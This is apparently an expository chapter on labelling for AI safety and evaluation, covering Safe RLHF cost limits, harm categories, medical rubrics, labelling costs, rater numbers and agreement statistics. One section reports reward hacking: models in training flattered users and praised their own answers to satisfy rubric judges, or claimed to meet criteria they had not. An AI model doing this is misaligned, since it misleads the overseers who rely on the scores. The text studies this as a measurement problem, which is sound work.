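−log(1 / (1 + exp(−s × C)))

where C is the cost that the model gives the response, and s is +1 if raters called it harmful and −1 if they called it harmless. The penalty is small when harmful responses have costs well above zero and harmless ones have costs well below. Zero therefore marks the boundary between safe and unsafe, which comparisons alone can't supply. Both answers about poisoning the dog would get a positive cost, whichever of them was worse.

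The training procedure then looks for the most helpful chatbot whose average cost stays below a limit. It maximises

average reward − λ × (average cost − limit)

and adjusts the weight λ as it goes. When the average cost is above the limit, λ rises and harm counts for more. When the chatbot is comfortably safe, λ falls. Dai and colleagues compared this with seven fixed weights on the cost, from 0.01 to 100. The very low and very high weights improved one quality at the expense of the other, and the middle ones still did worse than the adjustable weight, according to GPT-4 as judge. After three rounds of training with the adjustable weight, the share of responses that raters called harmful on the team's own test prompts had fallen from 53.08% to 2.45%.

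The value trade-off remains, but the developer now makes it by choosing the limit. Dai and colleagues set the limit to 0 in the first round and tightened it to −3 in the next two. They wanted every response to have a cost below zero, but that is hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so they applied the limit to the average cost. Four responses with costs of −4, −4, −4 and +10 would meet a limit of 0 because their average is −0.5, even though one of them is very harmful.

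A later experiment suggests that training on separate labels also produces better models. In *PKU-SafeRLHF*, Ji, Hong and colleagues (2024) collected both overall preferences and separate rankings for the same responses, trained three small models on each kind, and compared each trained model with its starting version.

| Starting model | More helpful than before: overall / separate labels | More harmless than before: overall / separate labels |
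|---|---|---|
| Alpaca1 | 81.4% / 87.3% | 86.1% / 86.5% |
| Alpaca2 | 84.3% / 87.4% | 88.6% / 94.0% |
| Alpaca3 | 82.5% / 87.8% | 86.8% / 92.5% |

Separate labels did better than overall preferences in all six comparisons, by 0.4 to 5.9 percentage points. But Ji and colleagues also changed the training method, using ordinary reinforcement learning for the overall preferences and the *Safe RLHF* method for the separate labels, so some of the improvement may come from that method's cost limit. The comparison of overall and separate labels in *Safe RLHF* has the same weakness.

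### Categories and severity

The label "unsafe" does not distinguish an insult from a plan for a terrorist attack. *PKU-SafeRLHF* also labels 265,000 question-response pairs by 19 categories of harm and three levels of severity.

Some categories concern harm to society: endangering national security or public health, disrupting public order, and damaging the environment. Others concern how people treat each other: violence, physical harm, psychological harm, mental manipulation, insults and discrimination. The rest are human trafficking, sexual content, drugs, animal abuse, economic crime, white-collar crime, cybercrime, violation of privacy and breach of copyright. One response can fall into several categories. In one of the paper's examples, a response explaining how to bribe an official without leaving evidence counts as a privacy violation, an economic crime and a white-collar crime.

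The severity level depends on how far the harm reaches and who would have to deal with it.

| Level | Impact | Response needed | Example from cybercrime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slight discomfort or limited social impact, with no law broken | Simple personal measures | Online pranks |
| Moderate | Noticeable damage to individuals, even death, possibly breaking the law | Government or professional help | Hacking a small business's servers |
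| Severe | Very serious harm to groups, such as mass casualties | National or international resources | Hacking vital national infrastructure |

With these labels, a developer can respond differently to different harms, for example by blocking instructions for an attack but only adding a caution to a rude joke. Ji and colleagues trained a classifier to assign the labels. It distinguished safe pairs from unsafe ones with 93% accuracy but did less well on the finer labels. Its F1 score was 0.49 for minor harm, 0.81 for moderate and 0.67 for severe. A high F1 score means that the classifier finds most of the cases at a severity level and rarely assigns that level wrongly. The classifier got the full set of categories exactly right for 71.3% of pairs.

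Some of that difficulty comes from the scheme, because its categories overlap. The labels for economic crime and white-collar crime have a correlation of 0.55, which means raters often assigned both. The instructions also let raters leave out a harm when another in the same response is much worse, so a response with no label for psychological harm may still involve some. A developer who trains a separate filter for each category would then train the psychological harm filter to classify such responses as free of it.

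The severity levels contain value judgements of their own. The death of one person counts as moderate harm, since severe harm has to affect a group. The definitions can also conflict with the examples. One example in the guide for raters is a response that advises a pupil to lure a schoolmate into an alley and beat him with an iron rod. The guide classes this as minor harm because the injuries are unlikely to threaten his life, but minor harm isn't supposed to break the law. Two careful raters could follow different parts of the guide and choose different levels.

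The 19 categories also have no clear place for a failure to warn. Physical harm comes closest, but a rater would have to count a missing warning as a cause of injury. If raters called response B safe, as the five raters did, B would get neither a category nor a severity level, so these extra labels would not reveal the problem. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that their list may not cover every kind of harm.

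GPT-4 proposed labels for each pair, with an analysis, and the raters revised their judgements after seeing them. Raters and GPT-4 agreed in 82.3% of cases, but the raters had seen GPT-4's suggestions, so this agreement isn't an independent check on either of them. Raters who had all seen the same suggestion would also tend to agree with each other, even where it was wrong.

### Rubrics and how a judge scores them

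A rubric with separate criteria for each prompt can break a judgement down much further. *HealthBench* (Arora, Wei and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) uses such rubrics to test how well chatbots handle conversations about health. A group of 262 physicians wrote 48,562 different criteria for its 5,000 conversations and gave each criterion between −10 and 10 points, with negative points for things a response should not do.

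A model judge, GPT-4.1, decides whether the response meets each criterion. The score is then:

score = points for all criteria met / total positive points available

For the wine question, a physician might write these criteria:

| Criterion | Points | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warns against combining the tablet with alcohol | 8 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Answers the question | 5 | Yes | No | Yes |
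| Refers the user to a pharmacist or doctor | 2 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Is clear to a lay reader | 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tells the user that a small amount of alcohol is fine | −10 | No | No | Yes |

A new response, C, reads "Doctors advise against mixing alcohol with this tablet, but one small glass is fine. Your pharmacist can tell you more." The positive criteria add up to 18 points. A scores 16/18, or 0.89, B scores 5/18, or 0.28, and C scores 8/18, or 0.44. C scores higher than B even though it gives dangerous advice, because its good points offset the bad one.

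A developer can prevent this by setting the score to zero whenever a response fails an essential safety criterion. C would then lose to B, but a single mistake by the judge on that criterion could also give a good response a score of zero. Either way, the result depends on the weights, as it did with the earlier rubric for these responses.

Arora and colleagues compared the judge, GPT-4.1, with physicians on whether responses met 34 widely applicable criteria. GPT-4.1 achieved a macro F1 (the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met") of 0.71. On five of the test's seven themes, it matched the physicians' answers better than the average physician did. This is good evidence for those 34 criteria, but most of the test's points depend on criteria that a physician wrote for one conversation, and the check did not include those. The effect of an error also depends on the criterion. A mistaken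 "yes" on the warning would raise B's score from 0.28 to 0.72, while a mistake on clarity would change it by 0.17.

The earlier rubric missed B's curt tone, and a rubric can miss dangerous advice in the same way. Suppose response D gives the right warning, tells the user she can take two tablets tomorrow if she skips tonight's, and refers her to a pharmacist. D meets every positive criterion and scores a perfect 1.0, because nobody wrote a criterion about doubling the dose. One safeguard is to ask raters for an overall judgement as well, and to look closely at responses that scored high but that raters disliked. Another is to end by asking raters whether anything else is wrong with the response.

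### Rubrics in training

Developers also use rubric scores as rewards in reinforcement learning, instead of training a reward model on comparisons. Paying experts to write criteria for thousands of training prompts would be expensive, so language models often write them. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), Gunjal, Wang and colleagues had a model write 7 to 20 criteria for each prompt, guided by a reference answer. The model also labelled each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid.

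The researchers tried two ways of turning the criteria into a reward. In one, the judge assessed each criterion separately, and a formula combined the results using fixed weights. In the other, the judge read the whole rubric and gave one overall score, which left the weighting to the judge. The overall score generally worked better. On *HealthBench*, a small model trained with rubrics scored up to about 30% higher, in relative terms, than one trained on ratings from a judge without a rubric.

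That result somewhat overstates the benefit of rubrics, because *HealthBench* itself scores responses with rubrics, and a model that has learned to cover many listed points will do well on such a test. The overall score was successful, but it reintroduces a single judgement at the last step, so a developer who sees the score fall can't tell which criterion was responsible.

A model in training can also learn to satisfy the list without giving better answers. In *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) found that their model had started opening with praise for the user's question and adding remarks about how good its own answer was. They wrote another rubric to penalise such tricks and used it in later rounds of training.

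This kind of cheating can take two forms, which need different checks. A model may persuade the judge that it has met a criterion when it hasn't, for example by announcing that it has considered all the risks. People who score the same responses with the same rubric can catch this, as two authors did in the reward-hacking study described earlier. But a model may also actually meet every criterion while getting worse in ways the rubric doesn't cover, perhaps by making each answer three times as long. People who apply the same rubric will then agree with the judge, so they have to compare the responses without it to notice the decline.

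### Written reasons and descriptions of intent

Labellers can use written reasons to record things that the listed criteria don't cover. Reasons are harder to count than ticked boxes, but a language model can learn from them directly because they are text.

To train classifiers that recognise harmful requests, Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026), in *Paved with True Intents*, had raters write one sentence about what the user was trying to achieve before deciding how harmful the request was. For example, one rater wrote that the user in a long role-play about a famous sharpshooter wanted tips for aiming in a video game, and labelled the request completely safe.

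Six students labelled prompts that were hard for an existing group of classifiers to classify. The dataset contains 1,724 labels with descriptions, covering 1,275 prompts. The typical description is 11 words long, and a label and description together took a median of 57 seconds. Ferrao and colleagues don't say how long the label alone would have taken, so how much time the description added is unknown.

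The researchers trained the same 8-billion-parameter model in two ways, once to produce only the label and once to write the intent and then the label. The label-only version reached an F1 score of 0.668 for harmful requests, and the version with intents reached 0.750. This large gain may be somewhat overstated, because they measured it on the same two datasets they had used to choose each version's training settings.

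Another experiment separates the effect of the descriptions of intent from that of careful labelling. The prompts came from a public dataset, and the students disagreed with 27.5% of its existing labels. Ferrao and colleagues trained a larger model on these prompts in three ways, using the old labels, the students' labels, or the students' labels and descriptions of intent. In each case, the model also learned from reasoning written by a stronger model. The F1 scores were 0.800, 0.811 and 0.822 respectively. The new labels and the descriptions each added about 0.011, much less than the gain in the simpler experiment. Descriptions of intent may help less when a model already learns from written reasoning.

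The best classifier was trained with reinforcement learning. Its reward was the product of several scores, and a wrong label made the whole reward zero, however well written the description was. Another model judged whether the classifier's description matched the human one. Adding rewards for the description raised the average F1 score on five public tests from 0.818 to 0.836. The judge was fairly rough. It agreed with an expert on 74% of 100 sampled descriptions, while a second person agreed with the expert on 80%.

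Whether people need to write the descriptions is less clear. The researchers trained 12 pairings of a stronger teacher model with a smaller student model, and adding intents helped in nine. Human-written intents gave the best result in six of those nine, and intents generated by the teacher did in the other three. A correct description also doesn't guarantee a correct label. In several harmless conversations, a classifier described the user's aim correctly but still labelled the request harmful, apparently because of an alarming word.

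## What labels cost and how to spend a fixed budget

Written reasons, extra questions and rubrics all take raters' time, so a developer who asks for them can afford to label fewer items. Whether they are worth the money depends on how much of a label's cost comes from producing the item, having a rater read it and answer the question, training the raters, and checking their work.

The developer pays for some of these once per item and for others once per rater. If N items each go to K raters, from a pool of R raters, the total is roughly

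total cost = N × c_item + N × K × c_rating + R × c_training

Here c_item is the cost of producing one item, c_rating is the cost of having one rater read it and answer (including any check on her answer), and c_training is the cost of training one rater.

The wine example is cheap to produce and to label, because a chatbot writes both responses in seconds and a rater reads them in under a minute. The record of an AI agent's work is also cheap to produce, but a rater may need 20 minutes to read it. A hard legal question may take one expert an hour to write but another only two minutes to judge.

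The longer an item takes to read, the less extra questions generally add to a rater's time as a percentage. If a rater spends 20 minutes reading an agent's record and 30 seconds on each answer, asking five questions instead of one adds about 10% to her time. If she spends 10 seconds reading a comment and 10 seconds on each answer, the four extra questions triple her time.

### Pay and time per label

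Crowd labels for short texts cost a few cents each. For *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech on TikTok, researchers paid crowd workers £9 an hour to label 5,000 items. The total was $416, or about 8 cents an item. In *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026), crowd workers labelled the opinions a text expressed about particular aspects of its subject. Having three workers label each example cost £0.41 per example, including platform fees.

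Work that needs more reading or more skill costs far more. The figures in the table come from five papers. In *From Variance to Invariance* (2026), students labelled the narratives in documents. *LexPilot* (2026) and *KoBLEX* (2025) are projects on legal questions, *MRMR* (2025) is a set of expert-level questions with images, and *ORCA* (2026) is a test of how well models translate data science code. The last column is pay multiplied by time.

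| Project | Work | Pay per hour | Time per item | Cost per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *LexPilot* | Student drafts a legal enquiry | $7 | 6 min | $0.70 |
| *LexPilot* | Legal expert judges whether it is complete | $15 | 1.1 min | $0.28 |
| *KoBLEX* | Legal expert revises or evaluates a question and answer | $30 | 1.9 min | $0.94 |
| *From Variance to Invariance* | Student labels a document, in a shorter and a longer task | €18.30 | 4 or 10 min | €1.22 or €3.05 |
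| *MRMR* | Rater labels a question in her own field | $7 | 10 min | $1.17 |
| *MRMR* | Another person validates the label | $7 | 4 min | $0.47 |
| *ORCA* | Data scientist translates a short piece of code | $24 | 20 min | $8 |
| *ORCA* | Senior expert verifies it | $24 | 15 min | $6 |
| *ORCA* | Data scientist translates a whole project | $24 | 1.5 h | $36 |
| *ORCA* | Senior expert verifies it | $24 | 1 h | $24 |

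Hourly pay varies about fourfold in this table, while time per item varies eightyfold. A developer can therefore usually save more by shortening the task than by finding cheaper raters. Checking also adds substantially to the bill, increasing the time per question by 40% in *MRMR* and about 70% in *ORCA*. Some of these times are the organisers' estimates. All the projects are academic, so commercial prices may be quite different.

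Unusable labels can make a low price misleading. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), people decided whether "they" referred to one person or several. Crowd labels cost $40.98 per 100, but the researchers had to pay every worker and used only some of their answers, so 100 usable labels cost $93.33. Labels from carefully recruited students cost $68.75 per 100. Per 100 correct labels, the paper lists the crowd as cheaper, at $59.82 compared with $85.13 for the students. But that crowd figure seems to be based on the price before exclusions, and a developer who doesn't know the right answers can't pick out the correct labels.

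Labels from language models can be far cheaper than human labels, but the saving depends on the model. In the TikTok study, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 labelled about 26,000 comments for $28, or roughly a tenth of a cent each, while a human label cost nearly 80 times as much. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* reports a cost per example of $0.0025 or less for a model that researchers run themselves and about $0.36 for one of the most expensive commercial models, close to the price of three crowd workers.

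### How much information a label carries

A label that is little better than a coin toss is poor value even if it is cheap. Developers can compare labels by measuring their information in bits. One bit is what a developer learns from a perfectly reliable answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers were equally likely beforehand.

Suppose every item has a right answer, and half the right answers are yes. Each rater is right with probability p, and one rater's mistakes are unrelated to another's. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the probability that they agree is

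a = p² + (1 − p)²

If raters are right more often than not, this gives p = (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2. A developer can therefore estimate how accurate raters are from how often they agree, without knowing any of the right answers. The information in one label is

1 − H(p), where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

H(p) is the uncertainty left after the developer sees the label. It is 1 when raters guess and 0 when they are always right.

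| Agreement between two raters | Accuracy of each rater | Bits per label |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 61.65% (overall preference) | 74% | 0.18 |
| 66.53% (safety) | 79% | 0.25 |
| 69.00% (helpfulness) | 81% | 0.29 |
| 80% | 89% | 0.49 |
| 90% | 95% | 0.70 |

The rows with a quality in brackets use the agreement rates from *Safe RLHF*. A helpfulness label carries about 1.7 times as much information as an overall preference, although the differences in agreement look small. A helpfulness label and a safety label together carry about 0.55 bits, roughly three times as much as one overall preference.

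The second question also takes less time than the first, because the rater has already read the responses. If reading takes 60 seconds and each answer takes 10, a single overall question yields about 0.15 bits per minute, and the two separate questions yield about 0.41.

This calculation overstates the benefit of asking separate questions if the two labels overlap. If the more helpful response is usually also the safer one, the safety label partly repeats the helpfulness label, so 0.55 bits is an upper limit. But even if half the information in the safety label were redundant, the two labels would still carry about 2.4 times as much as one overall preference.

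Whether the overall question has a right answer is more doubtful. If raters split because they weigh helpfulness and safety differently, none of them has made a mistake, and the 0.18 bits figure doesn't measure anything. The overall preference also gives the developer noisy evidence of how raters would make that trade-off, which the separate labels don't provide.

Shared mistakes cause a worse error in the other direction. The two raters who always picked the longer response agreed on every pair, so the formula would give a full bit per label. Their actual accuracy was 55%, which corresponds to less than 0.01 bits per label.

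Finally, the formula assumes balanced items, but harm labels are often far from balanced. If 5% of responses are harmful, even a perfect label carries only 0.29 bits on average, because the developer could guess that every response was harmless and be right 95% of the time.

The same reasoning applies to repeated labels. If raters are 74% accurate, a second rater's label on the same item adds about 0.14 bits, because it partly repeats the information in the first label. A label on a new item adds 0.18 bits. By this measure, labelling more items is the better choice if new items cost nothing.

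### More items or more raters per item

Suppose a developer wants to estimate a chatbot's average harmfulness score. The estimate is uncertain because the developer tests only some of the possible items and asks only some of the possible raters. If raters' errors are independent, its variance is

variance = s_item² / N + s_rater² / (N × K)

Here s_item² measures how much the true scores differ between items, and s_rater² measures how much raters differ about one item. If items are free, the budget fixes the total number of ratings, N × K, where N is the number of items and K is the number of raters per item. The s_rater² term then stays the same however the developer divides the ratings, while the s_item² term shrinks as N grows, so the best choice is one rater per item.

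Once items cost money, a developer may do better to use each one more than once. The best number of raters per item is then

K = √( (s_rater² × c_item) / (s_item² × c_rating) )

It rises when items are expensive or raters disagree a lot, and falls when ratings are expensive or items differ a lot.

*LexPilot* supplies realistic costs, $0.70 to draft an enquiry and $0.28 for an expert to judge it. Suppose experts rated such enquiries from 1 to 5, with a variance of 0.25 between items and 1.0 between raters. The best K would be √((1.0 × 0.70) / (0.25 × 0.28)), or about 3.2. With $1,000 to spend, the developer would get these results:

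| Raters per item | Items | Standard error of the average score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,020 | 0.035 |
| 3 | 649 | 0.030 |
| 10 | 286 | 0.035 |

With one rater per item, the developer would need about $1,360 to match the precision of three. But two or five raters per item would give a standard error within 3% of the lowest achievable, so a rough estimate of the variances from a small pilot is enough to choose the number of raters.

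The formula treats each rating as a fresh draw of error, but a severe rater is severe about every item she sees. If the same K raters label all N items, their habits add another term:

variance = s_item² / N + s_severity² / K + s_residual² / (N × K)

Adding items doesn't reduce the severity term, because the same raters label the new items. Suppose the budget is 1,000 ratings, items are free, the variance between items is 1 and the variance in severity is 0.25. The best design then has about 16 raters who each label 63 items. If one rater labelled 1,000 items, the result would be a precise estimate of that rater's average judgement, but the severity term would still be 0.25.

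The developer can also reduce the error from rater severity by splitting the items among many raters, with one rater per item. With 100 raters, the severity term becomes s_severity² / 100 even though K is still 1. The number of raters in the project therefore matters separately from the number per item, though a larger pool costs more to train.

### Why studies reach different answers

Published advice on how many raters should label each item ranges from one to 100, mostly because the studies were designed to measure different things.

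*Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2024) is about ranking machine translation systems. Professional translators marked each error in a translation and its severity, and a formula turned the marks into a score. The data covered 181 documents and 13 to 15 systems, depending on the language pair, with three raters for each document. The researchers then simulated smaller evaluations by drawing ratings from this data. They counted an evaluation as stable if, when they repeated it, every significant difference between two systems favoured the same one.

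Riley and colleagues found that, for the same total number of ratings, rating each document once gave more stable rankings than rating half as many documents twice. The simple variance formula predicts this when items are free, since the ranking depends only on average scores. They compared only one and two ratings per document, and they warn that raters with less expertise might need a different design.

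They also found that having the same rater judge every system's translation of a document made English-German rankings about twice as stable as assigning translations without restriction did, and it cost nothing extra. Because the rater's severity affects all the systems, it mostly cancels out, as it does when a rater compares two responses.

In *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) studied how to tell which of two models comes closer to human responses. No public dataset had enough raters per item, so they fitted statistical distributions to existing ratings, including ratings of the toxicity comments that Mishra and colleagues used. They then simulated a model that responded just as people do and a slightly worse one. When the total number of responses was fixed, collecting more per item, up to 100, made the difference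 between the models easier to detect. With 1,000 items, they needed at least 25 raters per item to detect it.

This result depends on the metric. Mean absolute error is the distance between a model's score and the average human score on an item, averaged over all items. Distances are never negative, so rating errors on different items can't cancel out. Suppose people's true average score is 0 on every item, individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1, model A always predicts 0, and model B always predicts 0.5. With one rater per item, the mean absolute error is about 0.80 for A and 0.90 for B, so rating noise hides most of B's error. With 25 raters per item, the values are about 0.16 and 0.50.

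The wider gap can more than make up for having fewer items. In this example, with a budget of 2,500 ratings, the gap is about 11 standard errors with one rater per item and about 15 standard errors with 25 raters per item.

A metric called wins counts the items on which A comes closer than B. Small changes in a score often don't change which one wins an item, so further responses per item help less, and Homan and colleagues concluded that the budget was better spent on more items. They also note that earlier work on training data, as opposed to test data, recommended labelling more items once each.

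Their K counts responses from the models as well as from people, so some of the benefit of a large K comes from averaging out the models' randomness, which a developer can do cheaply by running each model several times.

The highest numbers come from Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*. They resampled real ratings instead of fitting distributions, and kept track of which rater gave which rating. One of their datasets, DICES-350, contains 350 chatbot conversations, each labelled for safety by the same 123 people. With mean absolute error as the metric, the best number of raters per conversation was 40 when the researchers ignored raters' identities and 100 when they tracked them. On the toxicity comments, tracking identities raised the best number from 9 to 20.

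In the DICES-350 simulation, the chosen raters labelled every conversation, so only adding raters could average out differences in how severe they were. The result of 100 therefore partly reflects how many raters a project needs in total.

The best number also varied by metric and dataset in these results with tracked raters. Accuracy here means how often a model's majority answer matches the human majority.

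| Metric | DICES-350: ratings needed | Raters per item | Toxicity: ratings needed | Raters per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 5,000 | 40 | 2,500 | 1 |
| Mean absolute error | 1,000 | 100 | 1,000 | 20 |
| Wins | 1,000 | 100 | 2,500 | 4 |

A budget of 1,000 ratings covers only ten conversations if 100 raters rate each one. That was enough in the simulation because the worse model's errors were spread randomly across all kinds of conversation. A real chatbot may be reliable about most subjects and dangerous only about medicines, and a sample of ten conversations could easily miss that.

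The low numbers for toxicity also call for caution, because only five people rated each comment and a simulation with 20 raters has to reuse their answers. When Pandita and colleagues cut DICES-350 to five raters, its results resembled those for toxicity. Part of the contrast between the datasets may come from the size of the rater pools.

Developers who need a trustworthy score for each individual item have another reason to use several raters. Dalumura Hettige and Oppenlaender (2026), in *PainterBench*, collected creativity ratings for drawings by AI agents. They planned the number of raters with the Spearman-Brown formula, which gives the reliability of an average of k ratings when a single rating has reliability ρ:

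reliability of the average = k × ρ / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

Ratings from an earlier project had a reliability of 0.39, so five raters seemed enough to reach the target of 0.75, but a pilot led the researchers to use 12. This was sensible, because agreement between individual raters turned out to be only 0.25. Five raters would have given a reliability of about 0.63, while 12 gave 0.80. The researchers point out that the remaining noise doesn't bias each model's average score. If they had only wanted to rank the models, they could have used more drawings with fewer raters for each.

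### Choosing which items to label

So far each item has been as good as any other, but some labels are predictable before anyone pays for them. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the information that a comparison gives about the gap between two scores is proportional to

P × (1 − P)

where P is the predicted probability that the rater chooses A. The value is 0.25 when the result is a toss-up and about 0.05 when A has a 95% chance of winning, so the toss-up is worth about five times as much.

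A reward model also has to learn which features of a response earn a high score. Liu and colleagues show that a comparison is most informative for this purpose when its result is uncertain and the responses differ substantially. If two replies differ by one comma, the rater's choice is hard to predict, but the model learns almost nothing from it.

Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025), in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, tested how many comparisons a developer can save by choosing pairs well. They gave 100 simulated items hidden scores and compared several ways of recovering them. Their best method pairs items in rounds, like a chess tournament. The first round is random, and later rounds pair the items whose results are hardest to predict. This method used fewer than 2,500 comparisons on average, and random pairing with a Bradley-Terry model did better only with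 more than 17,500.

Savings will probably be smaller in practice than in the simulation. The simulated raters chose according to nearly the same formula that the method uses to pick pairs, and each item had one true score. With real people, the closest comparisons may be the ones on which raters have different priorities, and more labels won't settle those. The developer also has to wait for each round of answers before choosing the next pairs. A reward model must also score responses that nobody has compared, which the simulation didn't test.

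Developers can choose raters in a similar way. Liu and colleagues describe models that give each rater a reliability β, which multiplies the score gap in the Bradley-Terry formula. Near a toss-up, the information in a label grows with β squared, so one label from a rater with a β of 2 gives as much information as four labels from raters with a β of 1. But these models estimate reliability by how well a rater's choices follow a common set of scores, so a careful rater with unusual priorities will look unreliable. If a developer stops sending her items for that reason, new data will no longer include her view.

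Selective labelling is especially useful for rare harms, provided the developer doesn't treat the chosen items as a random sample. Suppose a classifier flags 1,000 of 10,000 responses as risky. Raters label 500 flagged responses and find 200 harmful, then label 500 unflagged ones and find 5. The developer has 205 harmful examples, whereas labelling 1,000 random responses would have found about 49. But the 20.5% harm rate among labelled responses greatly overstates the rate among all 10,000. Weighting each group's harm rate by the group's size gives the correct estimate of 4.9% (0.1 × 40% + 0.9 × 1%).

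### Correcting cheap model labels with a few human ones

A developer can have a model judge label everything and pay people to label a random sample, which shows how far off the judge is. Suppose the judge labels 10,000 responses and calls 8% of them harmful. People label a random 500 of these and call 60 harmful. The judge called only 40 of the 500 harmful, because it missed 25 harmful responses and wrongly flagged 5 harmless ones. The judge's rate in the sample is 4 percentage points too low, so the developer raises the overall estimate from 8% to 12%.

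The 500 human labels alone would also have given 12%, but with a standard error of about 1.5 points. The corrected estimate has a standard error of about 1.1 points, because only the 30 disagreements between the judge and people add much noise. To reach that precision without the judge, the developer would need roughly 850 human labels. This saving is useful but much smaller than the eightyfold difference in price. It increases with the judge's quality, and a nearly random judge saves nothing.

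Human labels can also improve the automatic scorer itself. *PainterBench* applied an existing scorer for human drawings to AI drawings and found that it mainly measured how much ink was on the canvas, with a correlation of 0.86. The researchers built a new scorer from the same human drawings, and its scores had a correlation of 0.75 with people's ratings of the AI drawings. After they refitted it on some of those ratings, that correlation reached 0.84 on held-out AI drawings, and the new scorer's correlation with ink fell from 0.77 to 0.64.

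Maia Polo, Nematzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Rich Insights from Cheap Signals*, combine many imperfect judges to find out how well each model does on each prompt. Their method describes every model by its level in a few hidden skills, every prompt by how much it demands them, and every judge by how much it rewards them. A model's predicted score multiplies the three numbers for each skill and adds up the results:

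score = Σ (model's skill × prompt's demand × rater's weight)

The method first learns all these numbers from plentiful judge scores. It then holds the models' and prompts' numbers fixed, and uses a small set of human labels to learn only the weights that people give each skill and where they divide the rating scale. This leaves few numbers to estimate, so the method needs few human labels. With as little as 10% of the human labels, Maia Polo and colleagues recovered rankings of models within categories of prompts. They also predicted the average scores of models for which the method had no human labels.

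The method can't recover a quality that every judge ignores. If no judge reacts to a curt tone, no hidden skill will represent it, and the human labels can't be used to give it a weight. An optional last step that adjusts all the numbers to the human labels may help, though it invalidates the usual confidence intervals. The basic method also treats people as a single rater, so it predicts a typical human score but not how individual raters would differ.

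Adding judges without any human labels is riskier. *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) found that more data can increase confidence in a wrong ranking when the ranking method assumes all model judges are equally reliable.

For example, a sharp judge might pick the better of two models 98% of the time when they are one point apart and almost always when they are two points apart, while another judge picks at random. Their pooled votes favour the better model 74% of the time for the one-point gap and 75% for the two-point gap. An ordinary Bradley-Terry model would estimate these gaps as 1.05 and 1.10, although the second is really twice the first. More votes make both estimates more precise but don't correct them. In simulations by Xu and colleagues, the ordinary model's 95% confidence intervals missed the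 true scores too often, and increasingly so as the data grew.

They solve this by estimating a separate sensitivity for each judge, like the β for human raters, and giving more weight to judges with higher sensitivity. In the simulations, this brought the intervals back to about 95% coverage. But the sensitivity measures how consistently a judge follows a ranking learned from the judges themselves. If nine out of ten judges reward length, the tenth will look unreliable, and only labels from outside the group, such as a modest number from people, can reveal the mistake.

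## How disagreement is measured and where it comes from

The cost formulas treated disagreement between raters as random error of a known size. In practice, a developer has to measure the disagreement and then check whether it is random.

### Percentage agreement, kappa and alpha

Percentage agreement is the share of items on which two raters give the same label. Suppose two raters each mark 10 of 100 responses harmful, with 5 responses marked by both. They agree on those 5 and on the 85 that neither marked, so their agreement is 90%.

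They would agree on most of these responses even if they marked at random. Two raters who each picked 10 responses blindly would both mark about 1 and both leave out about 81, which makes 82% agreement. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. In the example, kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44. Kappa is negative when raters agree less often than expected by chance.

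If the raters instead split the responses evenly between the two labels, the same 90% agreement gives a much higher kappa.

| | Harm is rare | Even split |
|---|---|---|
| Both raters say harmful | 5 | 45 |
| Only one says harmful | 10 | 10 |
| Neither says harmful | 85 | 45 |
| Agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 82% | 50% |
| Kappa | 0.44 | 0.80 |

The lower kappa reflects a real weakness. When one rater calls a response harmful, the other agrees only half the time if harm is rare, compared with 90% of the time with the even split.

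High percentage agreement can hide disagreement about which items deserve a rare label. In *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025), three model judges answered "no" for nearly every item in one category, so their percentage agreement was high. Their kappas were low because they didn't answer "yes" to the same few items.

Kappa becomes useless when nearly every item gets the same label. For *PairPref* (2026), two raters checked 200 pairs of test materials. One accepted all 200 and the other accepted 199. Agreement was 99.5%, but so was the agreement expected by chance, and kappa was 0. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports percentage agreement beside chance-corrected statistics because safety labels are often this lopsided.

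Researchers often call a kappa of 0.60 strong agreement, though the standard in some textbooks is 0.80. The two raters in the example agree on 90% of responses in both sets, but their kappa would fall below 0.60 on one set and reach 0.80 on the other. If a developer publishes the full counts, as in the table, readers can see which situation applies.

Cohen's kappa compares two raters who label the same items. Krippendorff's alpha allows any number of raters and missing labels, which makes it suitable for crowdsourced data, as *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) explains. Its formula counts disagreement instead of agreement:

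α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the observed disagreement, and D_e is the disagreement expected if someone shuffled all the labels among the items. When harm is rare in the example, the raters disagree on 10% of responses and shuffling would produce disagreement on about 18%, so alpha is 0.45, almost the same as kappa.

Alpha can also account for how far apart two ratings are. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) uses it this way for scores from 1 to 5. If differences are squared, as is usual, a disagreement between 1 and 5 counts 16 times as much as one between 1 and 2.

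### Expert raters who disagree about harm

In *DisaBench*, Kim, Tanase and Mallon (2026) tested three chatbots for harms to disabled people, such as telling a blind user to touch a hot pan to check whether an egg is done. Four raters with personal experience of disability rated all 175 prompts. Two of the four then labelled each of the 525 responses as harmful or safe.

| What the raters judged | Agreement |
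|---|---|
| Type of disability that a prompt concerns | α = 0.858 |
| Harmfulness of a prompt, 1 to 5 | α = 0.632 |
| Severity of a prompt, on three separate scales | α = 0.43 to 0.56 |
| Whether a response is harmful | Mean κ = 0.31, range 0.10 to 0.72 |

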